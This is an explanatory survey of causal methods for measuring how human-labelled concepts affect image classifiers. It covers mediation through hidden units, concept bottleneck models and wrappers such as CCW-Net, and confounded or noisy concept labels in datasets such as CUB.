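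Even with a perfect generator, "direct" only means "not through the chosen mediator". Researchers have to decide whether grey eyebrows and beards count as hair, and their decision moves part of the effect between direct and indirect. A concept can affect a classifier's output only by changing the image, which makes this use of "direct" different from most medical ones. Chen and Zhou, for example, use brain scans as the mediator between how a child was delivered and the child's later IQ, and the delivery could affect IQ in ways that don't show on the scan.

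### Direct and indirect effects on pixels

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues apply the same terms to the picture itself, with no classifier involved. In one version of their generator, g, the concepts c affect the picture both directly and by changing the latent code z, which represents unlabelled features such as handwriting style. The latent code is therefore a mediator. If c′ is the set of concepts after an intervention and z′ is the code the picture would then have had, the effects are

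direct effect = g(c′, z) − g(c, z)

indirect effect = g(c, z′) − g(c, z)

total effect = g(c′, z′) − g(c, z)

Each result is a map of the pixels that become lighter or darker. The image g(c, z′) has the original concepts c but the style z′ it would have had under the new ones, like a young face with an old person's hair.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested handwritten digits with random changes to the digit, thickness or brightness. The separate classifier recognised the intended digit in 99.1% of the pictures with only the direct effect and 99.4% of those with the total effect. The average brightness error was 1.89 for the direct effect and 2.01 for the total effect. They conclude that pictures with the total effect generally follow the new labels more closely but are more likely to depart from the original. They don't report these figures for pictures with only the indirect effect.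 For brain scans and chest X-rays, they used the version of the generator in which z doesn't depend on the concepts, so those results contain no indirect effect.

The size of the indirect effect depends partly on a chosen weight. To keep the edited digit similar to the original, the method computes z′ as a weighted mix of the code expected under the new concepts and the code z inferred from the original picture. If all the weight were on z, z′ would equal z and the indirect effect would be zero for every picture. There is also no true value of z to compare the result with, because nobody has labelled what the code represents.

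These definitions divide the effect of age differently than the face example did. The set c′ contains all the concepts after the intervention, including those that changed as a result. If age and grey hair were both labelled, greying would therefore be part of the direct effect on the pixels.

A large effect on the pixels doesn't imply a large effect on the classifier's score. Turning hair grey changes thousands of pixels, but a classifier that ignores hair would give both pictures the same score. To measure the effect on the score, researchers have to run the classifier f on each picture and subtract the scores. For example, the direct effect is f(g(c′, z)) − f(g(c, z)).

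## How much of the effect runs through a given part of the network?

A photograph can affect a classifier's score only through the network's hidden units, so those units are mediators too. They are easier to study than hair colour because a researcher can read any unit's activation for any picture and overwrite it before the rest of the network runs.

Let x be the portrait of a young person with dark hair, and x′ an edited version with an old face and grey hair. V is a group of units in one layer, R is all the other units in that layer, and Φ is the rest of the network, which turns V and R into a score. The researcher runs both portraits, records the activations, and then runs Φ on two mixtures of them:

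indirect effect through V = Φ(V(x′), R(x)) − Φ(V(x), R(x))

direct effect = Φ(V(x), R(x′)) − Φ(V(x), R(x))

If V carried only hair colour, the invented face classifier would score 0.1 for the original, 0.5 for the first mixture, 0.6 for the second and 0.9 for x′. The indirect effect would be 0.4, the direct effect 0.5 and the total effect 0.8, with an interaction of −0.1.

To create these mixtures, the researcher only has to copy some numbers from one run to another. Lighting and make-up can't confound the step from units to score, because they affect the score only through the layer, and the researcher sets the whole layer. But the units may not represent the concept the researcher has in mind, and the network may never produce the mixture by itself.

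### What does a unit stand for?

In the invented street photographs, cars had no effect on the score, but a researcher could mistake a layer's bicycle unit for a car detector. Switching that unit from 0 to 1 would raise the score by 0.8, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that cars raise the score, even though the intervention on the unit was exact.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, warns that units often correlate with a concept without mediating its effect. A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have units, by representing each concept as a direction that involves many units. Researchers have nonetheless found units in an image generator that produce trees or windows, and confirmed this by switching them off and on. But in a network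 with n units, checking every group of units would take 2ⁿ tests, and checking every direction is impossible because there are infinitely many.

Switching a unit off can also make it seem less important than it is. Mueller and colleagues report that when researchers disable one attention head, a component that moves information between parts of the input, other heads sometimes compensate. The score may then barely change even though the network normally uses the disabled head.

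### Combinations that never occur

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine the other difficulty in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations that real pictures produce all lie within a circle of radius 1. One picture gives the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first picture's first value with the second picture's second value gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging enough coordinates this way eventually produces points outside the shape, unless the shape is a box lined up with the units.

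This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But suppose a later unit outputs the amount by which the sum of the two activations exceeds 1.5. No real picture would activate it, because the sum can't exceed 1.41 inside the circle. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the unit would output 0.5, and the researcher would measure an effect along a route that the network never uses.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. One of the methods learns which combinations of activations to exchange, without changing the language model itself. Adding a penalty to that learning step kept the altered activations closer to natural ones, and the method was just as accurate. For image classifiers, a simpler precaution is to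 copy activations from real or realistic pictures instead of setting them to arbitrary values. The copied and original activations are then each natural, though their combination may not be.

### Chest X-ray concepts

*Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration of the approach, on a classifier of chest X-rays. The data came from a public collection of 473,000 X-rays and 206,000 radiology reports. The concepts were observations that radiologists often mention when explaining a diagnosis, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. A program labeled each observation as affirmed, denied, uncertain or unmentioned in each report, so nobody had to label the X-rays by hand.

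To find the units for a concept, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict the concept from the activations in one layer. They added a lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, and the units with non-zero weights became the concept's mediator, V.

An image generator then altered each X-ray until the classifier reversed its diagnosis. The researchers measured effects as proportions of the original score, so the indirect effect was

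IE = E[Φ(V(x′), R(x)) / Φ(V(x), R(x)) − 1]

The total effect was 0.97 for an enlarged heart, 0.89 for fluid around the lung and 0.96 for fluid in the lung tissue. The formula as printed gives a negative number when the score falls, and a fall can't be larger than 1, so these figures are presumably the sizes of falls. If so, the edited X-rays kept only 3% to 11% of the original score.

The network had four blocks of layers, and the researchers tested the second, third and fourth. The third gave the most accurate concept predictions and the largest indirect effects. Randomly chosen units had little effect, which is good evidence that the selected units matter to the diagnosis. It doesn't show that they matter because of the concept, since the regression, like TCAV, finds whatever predicts the concept. Singla and colleagues also note that one unit could belong to several concepts, so the indirect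 effects of those concepts would partly run through the same units.

For each diagnosis, the ranking by indirect effect had the same top ten concepts as TCAV, and the same top three, though in a slightly different order. This agreement doesn't rule out confounding, because both methods began with linear models trained on the same labels. If a concept's label tended to accompany something else the classifier used, both methods would have ranked that concept too high. The edited X-rays don't solve this problem, because the generator changed whatever would reverse the diagnosis rather than one concept at a time.

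Finally, Singla and colleagues fitted a small decision tree that predicts the classifier's diagnosis from the concept scores, so that a radiologist could follow a few yes-or-no rules. They measured the tree's recall, which is the share of the classifier's positive diagnoses that it reproduced. Recall rose and then fell as they gave the tree more concepts in order of importance, and they read this as support for the ranking. But a tree that gave everyone a positive diagnosis would have perfect recall, and even a tree that matched every diagnosis could arrive at its diagnoses by different steps from the network's.

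### Gender bias in an object detector

The mediator can also be a whole module. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies GLIP, a model that finds objects in a photograph from a written list of possible categories. GLIP has one module that processes the image, another that processes the text, and a fusion module that combines the two.

The outcome was a measure of gender bias over a whole collection of pictures. For each kind of object, the researchers calculated how often GLIP reported it when it wasn't there, separately for photographs of men and of women, then added up the absolute differences between the two rates across all kinds of object. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the bias was 1.434. GLIP falsely reported furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

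They then masked the pixels of the person in the picture, or replaced "man" and "woman" in the text with "person". To measure indirect effects, they left the input unchanged but set the attention heads in one module to the values those heads would have for the masked picture or the edited text.

| Intervention | Fall in bias, MS-COCO | Fall in bias, PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Person masked in the picture | 32.6% | 13.0% |
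| Gender words replaced in the text | 15.5% | 5.6% |
| Fusion module only, set as if the person were masked | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Fusion module only, set as if the words were replaced | 13.2% | 0.5% |

Masking the person reduced the bias about twice as much as changing the words. Weng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the text was only a list of categories. Doing both reduced the bias more than either alone, but less than the sum of the two reductions.

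Their further conclusion, that the image module contributes more than the fusion module, doesn't follow from these numbers. The 32.6% is the effect of changing the picture, not the image module. Setting only the image module's attention heads produced about 53% of the masking effect, or roughly 17% of the bias if that figure refers to MS-COCO. That is slightly less than the 18.1% for the fusion module. The two modules' effects also can't be separate shares of a whole, because the image module feeds into the fusion module and part of the effect runs through both.

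Masking a person also removes their clothes and whatever they are holding, and leaves a blank shape behind. Any of these changes could affect which objects GLIP falsely reports. Chance also inflates the bias score, because absolute differences never cancel out. Weng and colleagues split the pictures of men at random into two groups and compared them, which gave a score of 0.278. The same test on the pictures of women gave 0.359. For the smaller PASCAL-Sentence collection, the scores were 0.341 and 0.381. These are about half of its total bias of 0.763, so its small percentages may be mostly noise.

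The researchers used these results to decide where to intervene. They averaged each photograph's image features with those of a version showing a face of the other gender, which reduced the bias by 22.0% on MS-COCO and 9.0% on PASCAL-Sentence. The corresponding change to the text module reduced it by 7.8% and 1.2%. The image change lowered GLIP's average precision at finding objects in MS-COCO only slightly, from 46.6 to 46.2. The larger reductions from the image change are practical evidence that the image route matters more than the text route, whatever the exact shares are.

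### Predicting a concept and using it

In both studies, the researchers had to search for concepts in a network that nobody had designed to contain them. A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid that search by predicting a fixed list of labelled concepts from the image, then predicting the class from those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the design in 2020 with a bird classifier that first predicts features such as a yellow belly or a pointed beak.

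Developers usually check such models by measuring how accurately they predict the concepts and the class. Neither accuracy shows whether the class prediction depends on the concepts in the way their names suggest. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird classifier that correctly reports red plumage for every cardinal while the crest determines its class prediction.

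A classifier can be accurate even without meaningful concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the concepts with random combinations of a network's activations. As the number of combinations grew, classifiers trained on them came close to the original network's accuracy.

Real concept scores can also carry more information than their names imply. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) studies CUB, the standard collection of labelled photographs of 200 bird species. Classifiers that received the true concept labels identified only about 37% of the birds correctly, whereas models that predict the concepts from the image typically score over 70%. (The labels presumably varied between pictures of the same species, since labels fixed for each species would nearly identify the species.) The additional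 accuracy must come from information that the labels don't contain. For example, the score for "curved beak" might reflect the look of the whole bird.

### How CCW-Net works

Rountree and colleagues try to train a network so that its output depends on the right concepts, and then to measure how much it does. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network, or CCW-Net, leaves an existing network unchanged and adds two parts after its last hidden layer. An encoder turns that layer's activations into one vector for each concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can record how the concept appears, such as how sharply an aircraft is climbing. A head then combines the vectors into an output.

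The head multiplies each vector by a set of weights and adds the results, with no constant terms, so a vector of length zero adds nothing. Zeroing a concept differs slightly from deleting it, because the zero vector still takes up some of the head's attention and slightly reduces the weight of the others. The input can reach the output only through the concept vectors, so it has no direct effect on the output. Rountree and colleagues also prove that nothing confounds the vectors' effect on the output, because the output depends only on the vectors and any random noise in the head.

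Training has two ordinary goals, a correct output and vector lengths that match the concept labels, and adds penalties for breaking three conditions. In the formulas, M is the full set of vectors, h(M) is the output, h(0) is the output when every vector is zero, and h(j) is the output when every vector except concept j's is zero.

- **Necessity:** if concept j is absent, replacing its vector with one typical of its presence should leave h(M) unchanged.
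- **Sufficiency:** h(0) plus the sum of h(j) − h(0) over the concepts that are present should equal the correct output.
- **Independence:** h(M) − h(0) should equal the sum of h(j) − h(0) over all the concepts.

A fourth, optional penalty keeps a few of the concepts that are present from accounting for the whole effect. The replacement vectors for the necessity condition come from a separate model, which learns what each concept's vector usually looks like when the concept is present or absent.

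The necessity condition is odd for anyone interested in CaCE, because it trains the network to ignore the addition of an absent concept, which is half of what CaCE measures. The condition makes sense for the aircraft in the experiments, which can't climb and dive at once, so the head can learn to disregard "dive" when it is added to a climbing aircraft. In a face classifier, the same penalty would push the effect of giving a young person grey hair towards zero, even if grey hair should affect the classification. The independence condition also discourages interactions between concepts, so it would be a poor fit for a class that depends on two concepts occurring together.

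### Exchanging vectors between similar inputs

To measure the effects after training, Rountree and colleagues use a different procedure, based on the interventional effects for several mediators. In the aircraft task, one plane follows another. At every moment, the following plane is in either lead pursuit (its nose points ahead of the other plane) or lag pursuit (its nose points behind it), and is either climbing or diving. To compare climbing with diving during lead pursuit, for example, the procedure finds similar moments of both kinds for each test moment. It then builds mixed sets of vectors, some from a climbing moment and some from a diving one. The "climb" and "dive" vectors always switch together, so every mixture has a combination of labels that occurs in the data.

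A vector's effect is the change in the output when that vector switches, averaged over every possible order of switching. For example, suppose the network's pitch command is 0.6 when all the vectors come from climbing. It becomes −0.4 if only the climb–dive pair switches, 0.5 if only the "lead" vector switches, and −0.6 if both do. Switching the "lag" vector makes no difference.

- If the pair switches first, it contributes −1.0 and the "lead" vector −0.2.
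- If the "lead" vector switches first, it contributes −0.1 and the pair −1.1.
- The averages are −1.05 for the pair and −0.15 for the "lead" vector, which add up to the total change of −1.2.

Averaging over orders avoids the arbitrary choice of order that gave hair two different shares in the face example. It also makes the vectors' effects add up to the total change between the mixtures.

Rountree and colleagues report the share of the effect carried by the concepts that are present. In the aircraft task, however, they calculate each concept's effect only from comparisons in which that concept's own label stays the same. In the example, they would count the −0.15 for "lead" and the 0 for "lag", but not the −1.05 for the pair whose labels changed. The share therefore shows how little of the effect runs through the absent concepts when something else changes, not how much of the difference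 between climbing and diving runs through the vectors named "climb" and "dive". If the "lead" vector also encoded whether the plane was climbing, the share for present concepts would even rise.

### What CCW-Net achieved

The other two tasks were driving a simulated car and identifying the 200 bird species from photographs. The car task has three concepts, "left", "right" and "straight", and the bird task has 112. The earlier model was CW-Net for the aircraft and the car, and Koh's concept bottleneck model for the birds. CW-Net is a similar wrapper that represents each concept by a single number. The last column gives the share that the concepts that are present would carry if every concept had the same effect.

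| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | Earlier model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% | 33% |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% | about 6% |

CW-Net predicted the aircraft concepts correctly 91.2% of the time for lead or lag and 98.2% for climb or dive, but its present concepts had no more influence than its absent ones. The bird models predicted 99.6% (CCW-Net) and 97.7% (concept bottleneck) of the concept labels correctly, a much smaller gap than the one between 91.3% and 41.6%.

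The most convincing evidence that a network can stay accurate while relying less on the present concepts comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong labels. When Rountree and colleagues corrupted 10% of the aircraft labels, a wider version of CCW-Net distinguished lead from lag pursuit with 96.2% accuracy, down from 96.4%, but the share of the effect carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. This is probably because, with 10% of the labels wrong, the best length for an absent concept's vector rises from zero to something closer to 0.1, so absent concepts start to affect the output. When only a tenth of the data was labelled, the share was still 93.3%.

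Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its structure rather than the causal penalties. The penalties added about 6 points to the share on the aircraft and about 2 on the car, where the difference is within the margin of error. The version that reached 89.8% on the car represented each concept by a single number and had an average squared error 28 times that of CW-Net, although both could drive round the track. With 16 numbers per concept, the error was much closer to CW-Net's, and the share was 75.3% with the penalties and 63.5% without.

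The penalties mattered most when Rountree and colleagues added a placebo, an extra concept that ought to have no effect. The placebo carried 98.2% of the measured effect on the aircraft without the penalties, and still carried 28% to 36% with them, depending on the network's width. An auditor who saw a real concept with a share that large would probably conclude that the concept was an important cause.

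### Why the bird result is weaker than it looks

The comparison on photographs is the most relevant to image classifiers, but it tests less of CCW-Net than the other comparisons do. Neither bird model used the causal penalties. The researchers couldn't use the exchange procedure either, because the bird concepts have no mutually exclusive alternatives. Instead, they set each concept to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed.

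Setting an absent concept to "absent" should change nothing. In CCW-Net, training has already pushed an absent concept's vector close to zero, where it adds almost nothing to the output, so the high share for present concepts is largely a result of how the model is trained. The concept bottleneck model gives an absent concept a small probability, such as 0.02, and setting that to zero can change the output slightly. On average, only about 7 of the 112 concepts were present in a picture, and the small changes from the other 105 or so add up to 58.4% of the total change. The bottleneck model still relied on its concepts far more selectively than that figure suggests, because the average share was 5.9% for each present concept and 0.56% for each absent one, so a present concept had about eleven times the effect.

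The test also can't detect legitimate uses of a concept's absence. For example, the lack of a crest could help rule out a cardinal. Measuring that would require switching the absent concept on.

The near-perfect concept accuracy should also be discounted somewhat. Every picture of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species can get them right without detecting the features. The underlying network had also trained on about 80% of the test pictures. Rountree and colleagues don't report how often either bird model identified the species correctly, so it isn't clear how the difference in shares affected performance.

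All these effects describe the wrapper, not the original network. The wrapper takes the original network's last hidden layer as input but replaces its final step, and in the bird task it was trained on the true species rather than on the original network's predictions. The two models could therefore give different predictions, or reach the same prediction in different ways. Rountree and colleagues say that they measure effects from the concept vectors to the output, not from the image. Finding out whether a yellow belly in a photograph changes the original classifier's score still requires editing the photograph.

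### Building the graph into the classifier

CCW-Net treats the concepts as parallel mediators, with no arrows between them. Two other designs from 2025 let some concepts cause others inside the network. In *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), the network learns the arrows during training, with penalties that keep the graph sparse and free of loops. Each concept, including the class, depends on its parents in the graph and on an embedding, a list of numbers that the network computes from the image.

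The graph describes how the model makes predictions, not how the world works. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer and then a heart attack from smoking. The first arrow reverses the real causal direction but may still describe the model accurately. Similarly, when they set "wearing lipstick" to "yes" for one CelebA portrait, the model also changed its answers for "attractive" and "heavy make-up" to "yes".

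The model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. Averaged over all the labels, it was right 78.2% of the time on CelebA, compared with 79.6% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 93.3% and 94.9%. To test the graph, the researchers chose a concept and another that it affected, fixed every concept on the paths between them, and measured how much of the effect remained. None remained in their models, while 98% to 100% remained in standard concept bottleneck models.

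That contrast follows from the designs. In a standard bottleneck model, every concept has its own arrow to the class, so fixing the other concepts can't block its effect. The practical benefit is still real, because a user can cut off one route and know that the graph contains no other.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* aims for a graph that matches the world as well. A causal discovery algorithm proposes the arrows, and a language model with access to relevant documents decides the doubtful ones, answering each question ten times. On simulated data with known graphs, the language model reduced the number of wrong arrows from 17 to 7 in a 17-arrow graph about proteins, but left all 22 errors in a 66-arrow graph about hailstorms. On CelebA, the classifier was 74.7% accurate at predicting whether a person's mouth was slightly open, compared with 75.0% for an ordinary network and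 about 71% for standard bottleneck models.

In one experiment, every odd digit was green during training, and the colours were reversed in the test. All the models failed at first because the part that reads the image had learned the wrong association. For one model, the causal discovery step had proposed an arrow from colour to whether the digit was odd or even, but the language model had removed it. When the researchers supplied the correct digit, that model's accuracy rose to about 90%, well above the others, which still used the colour.

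Another experiment simulated a hiring manager who favours attractive actors. The researchers added two invented labels to CelebA: "qualified", which depended on attractiveness, and "should be hired", which depended on "qualified" and on having a pointed nose. When they fixed "qualified" and switched "attractive" on and off, the effect on hiring was 0.0% in the causal model and 21.9% in a standard bottleneck model. The effect in the bottleneck model had been 12.3% before they fixed "qualified".

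The 0.0% applies to the network's "attractive" variable, not to the person's appearance in the photograph. In both designs, the image can also influence each prediction through the embeddings. On a simulated chest disease dataset, removing several concepts lowered a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.2% to 56.0%, but the causal model's only from 71.4% to 70.8%, because the embeddings supplied the information the missing concepts had carried. An attractive face could also influence the hiring decision through the embeddings, even with "qualified" fixed. Editing the face and rerunning the whole classifier would show whether it does.

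## What if the concept labels themselves are confounded?

Most methods for measuring a concept's effect rely on labels, even if only to train an image generator, and annotators' mistakes can depend on the picture. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, describe a photograph of a pelagic cormorant, a dark seabird, from the CUB collection. The annotator marked its back and upper tail as definitely green, apparently because of the picture's colour and reflections. On a scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), the species averages only 0.12 for a green back and 0.07 for a green upper tail.

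The light that misled the annotator also changed the pixels, so it is a common cause of the label and the image, though it has nothing to do with the bird's species. Such an error can make a concept appear to affect the classifier's score when it doesn't. Suppose 100 photographs show a species whose back is never green. In 20 of them the water casts a green light, and annotators mark half of those 20 birds as green-backed. A classifier gives the species a score of 0.7 in green light and 0.5 otherwise, and ignores the colour of the back. The 10 marked photographs average 0.7, while the other 90 average (10 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.5) / 90 ≈ 0.52, so a green back appears to raise the score by 0.18.

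Adjusting for species wouldn't remove this error, because all the birds are the same species. A generator trained on the labels could also mistakenly add green light when someone asks for a green back.

### Instrumental variables

Economists and epidemiologists have a method for handling confounders that nobody has measured. Suppose a survey finds that people score 5 points higher on a fitness test for each extra hour they exercise per week. Part of this difference comes from confounding, because healthy people exercise more and would do better on the test anyway. A clinic then tosses a coin for each patient to decide who gets a free gym pass. On average, patients with a pass exercise for 3 hours a week and score 52, while those without one exercise for 2 hours and score 50. The coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's health, so if the pass affects fitness only through exercise, the extra hour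 must have produced the extra 2 points.

The pass is an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument must affect the cause, be independent of the hidden confounder, and affect the outcome only through the cause.

Two-stage regression turns this into a general procedure. The first stage predicts each patient's hours from the pass alone, which gives 3 for everyone with a pass and 2 for everyone without one. These predictions contain no information about health. The second stage predicts fitness from the predicted hours and estimates an effect of 2 points per hour.

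### The species as an instrument

Bahadori and Heckerman use the true class, here the species, as the instrument. Their model has three equations:

d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

The species y determines the bird's real features d, apart from some noise. The annotator's labels c equal those features plus an error that depends on the hidden context u, such as the lighting. The image x depends on the context and the features. It also depends directly on the species, through f₃, because a species has traits that nobody labelled. The crucial assumption is that u is independent of y, so every species appears in the same mix of contexts.

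Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = f₁(y) + ε_d + h(u). The average label for one species is then

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u) | y] + E[ε_d | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + E[ε_d]

The last step uses the independence assumption. If each context is equally common for every species, the average error is also the same for every species. The last two terms are then constant across species, so differences between the species averages reflect only f₁.

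The second equation can't hold exactly for labels capped at 1, because a reflection can't raise the score of a bird already labeled definitely green. This does little harm. If reflections turn 10% of "absent" labels into "present", a species in which a share s of birds have green backs will have an average label of 0.1 + 0.9s. The species keep their order, but the differences between them shrink by a tenth.

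The direct route from species to image is a bigger problem. The gym pass had to affect fitness only through exercise, but a species can affect the image without going through the labelled features. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge both routes and attribute as much as possible to the concepts and only the remainder to the direct route. Averaging can still remove the annotators' errors, but a network trained on the averages may use the wrong part of the bird.

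### Training on species averages

The corrected model is a concept bottleneck model with different labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Average each concept's labels over the training photographs of each species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image, with a measure of uncertainty for each one.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from the concepts. For each picture, draw 25 sets of concept values that fit the first network's predictions, and average the second network's outputs.
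4. Subtract each concept's average over all pictures from its predicted value, which removes the constant, and rank the concepts by the result.

The first network predicts the concepts from the image, so a new photograph needs no species label. For the cormorant, it predicted 0.11 for a green back and 0.16 for a green upper tail. In some other pictures, including two of ivory gulls, the annotators had recorded ten unusual colours as not visible, which counts as 0.5. The network predicted 0.08 for a green back on an ivory gull, close to the species average of 0.06.

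Bahadori and Heckerman suggest correcting TCAV in the same way, by using the averages in place of the original labels.

### How good is the evidence?

To look for confounding, Bahadori and Heckerman predicted the annotators' labels in two ways, from the image and from the species average. They compared the predictions with the labels using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The predictions from the image were better for 112 of the 312 concepts. (These are not the 112 concepts that most bottleneck models use.) The ten concepts with the largest gap were all colours of the back or upper tail, such as green, purple or iridescent.

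Context could explain this, since it affects both the image and the label. But a photograph also shows how one bird differs from others of its species. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge that variation in the concepts themselves could produce the same pattern without confounding.

They then compared an ordinary bottleneck model with the corrected one.

| Measure | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
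| Rank correlation between image-based and species-based concept predictions, all concepts | 0.406 | 0.508 |
| The same for the ten colour concepts | 0.283 | 0.389 |
| Correct species among the model's top five | 39.5% | 49.3% |

The higher correlations are almost guaranteed, because the corrected network learned to predict the species averages. The gain in accuracy is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the method removed confounding. A list of 312 averages practically identifies a species, so training on them teaches the network to recognise species, which could raise accuracy even if every original label were right.

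A simulation provides better evidence, because the true concepts are known. Bahadori and Heckerman generated 100 numbers for the class and 100 for the context, then mixed them to produce labels and "images". With ordinary training, the estimated concepts stayed biased no matter how much data there was. The images contained the same context as the labels, so more data only helped the model predict the labelling errors. The corrected estimates were closer to the truth, and became nearly perfect with enough data when class and context affected separate dimensions. However, the simulation drew the context independently of the class and left out the direct route from class to image, so it shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

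In a remove-and-retrain test on the birds, the researchers set the lowest-ranked concepts to zero, retrained the network that predicts the species, and measured the change in accuracy. As they removed more concepts, up to 95% of them, the corrected model kept more of its original accuracy than the uncorrected one. Its ranking is therefore better at finding concepts that help to predict the species. But a "green back" score that actually detected green water could also pass this test if it helped to identify seabirds.

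### When the context depends on the species

Many species live in particular places, so the independence assumption is doubtful for wildlife photographs. Suppose 80% of the photographs of a black seabird show it at sea, and reflections lead annotators to mark a quarter of those birds as green-backed. The seabird's average green-back label will be 0.20, while the average for a black forest bird that nobody photographs near water will be 0. Averaging removes the differences between photographs of the seabird but keeps the false difference between the two species. Subtracting a constant doesn't help, because the error differs between species. Such errors are likely for cormorants and gulls, which feature prominently in Bahadori and Heckerman's examples.

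The problem also occurs beyond birds. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) cite a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, because snow was more common in pictures of one animal than the other.

Averaging also discards real differences within a species. If half the photographs of a species show red males and half show brown females, the average for "red" is 0.5, and the network learns to predict 0.5 for both. This may even have happened with the cormorant. The species is also called the violet-green cormorant, after the gloss on its dark feathers, so the annotator may have seen a real color.

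Most bottleneck models trained on CUB use a cruder version of the same correction, in which every photograph of a species gets the label most common for that species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that this majority vote improves performance because the original labels are so noisy, but warns that it may make models less fair. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* finds that the original and majority labels agree only 82% of the time. Agreement rises only to 84% among labels that annotators were sure of, so guesswork isn't the main reason the labels differ. Often the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, or the bird differs from most of its species.

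The audit also trained models that score each concept from a small patch of the image, to show where the evidence for each concept comes from. For concepts about the body, the strongest evidence was close to the right part 46% of the time when each photograph had its own label, but 18% of the time with species-level labels. The models trained on species-level labels mostly used the head instead, because it is a good predictor of the species, which determines every label. A correction meant to remove the background's influence from "black belly" can therefore turn it into a score for the shape of the head.

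### Cleaner concepts are not measured effects

Bahadori and Heckerman contrast their method with Goyal and colleagues' and say the choice between them depends on which assumptions fit the problem. The two methods also have different targets. CaCE concerns a trained classifier's output, but in Bahadori and Heckerman's equations y is the true species, and no variable represents a classifier's prediction. They train a new model whose concepts are meant to match their names better. If an existing classifier relies on green light, correcting the concept labels won't change that.

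Better labels could still help to measure CaCE, for example if they are used to train a generator to draw green backs. But species averages are a poor choice for estimating effects from a table of labels and outputs. They give every picture of a species the same value, and back-door adjustment for species is impossible unless the labels vary within a species.

### Random errors and machine-made labels

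Recent work on bad concept labels has concentrated on random errors. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun et al., 2025) flipped each CUB label with a fixed probability before training. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's accuracy at identifying birds fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, although it still predicted 85.4% of the concepts correctly. Accuracy fell more than average for about 23% of the concepts, and these accounted for most of the loss in performance. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this group.

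In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that training itself introduces label errors. For example, random cropping may cut off a bird's tail while the label still gives the tail's colour. They propose a training objective that compares each label with one drawn from the model's own predictions, and changes the model only when the two differ. In one test, they flipped 10% of the labels that annotators were sure of and up to 40% of those that annotators were least sure of. The new objective raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%.

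Neither study tested errors that depend on the light or the background, which are harder to correct. Random flips are unrelated to the image, so they tend to cancel out over many pictures. But a network can learn an error that occurs whenever the light is green. Its predictions will then match the wrong labels, so Penaloza and colleagues' objective won't correct those labels.

Labels from AI models may be especially prone to this kind of error. Developers increasingly use models such as CLIP to score concepts instead of paying annotators, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes in similar pictures. Hausladen and colleagues found that lighting affects how CLIP matches faces to words. The CUB audit cites a test of bottleneck models built without human labels. When researchers deleted the part of the picture that showed the concept, the concept scores kept 87–90% of their value, so most of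 the evidence for them must have come from elsewhere in the picture.

### Concept leakage

Even when every label is correct, a concept's content may not match its name. A bottleneck model's concept scores can carry extra information about the class or about other concepts, which is called concept leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct labels were therefore always "no", so the labels could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the first network's two scores identified odd and even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly more like a 4 gets a slightly higher "is a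 4" score, so small differences in the scores carry information about the digit's shape.

Leakage can be much stronger when the model learns the concepts and the class together, because storing extra information in the concept scores can then improve its class predictions. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using one concept at a time. Predictions from the true value of a single concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models, which were also meant to use a single concept, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50.

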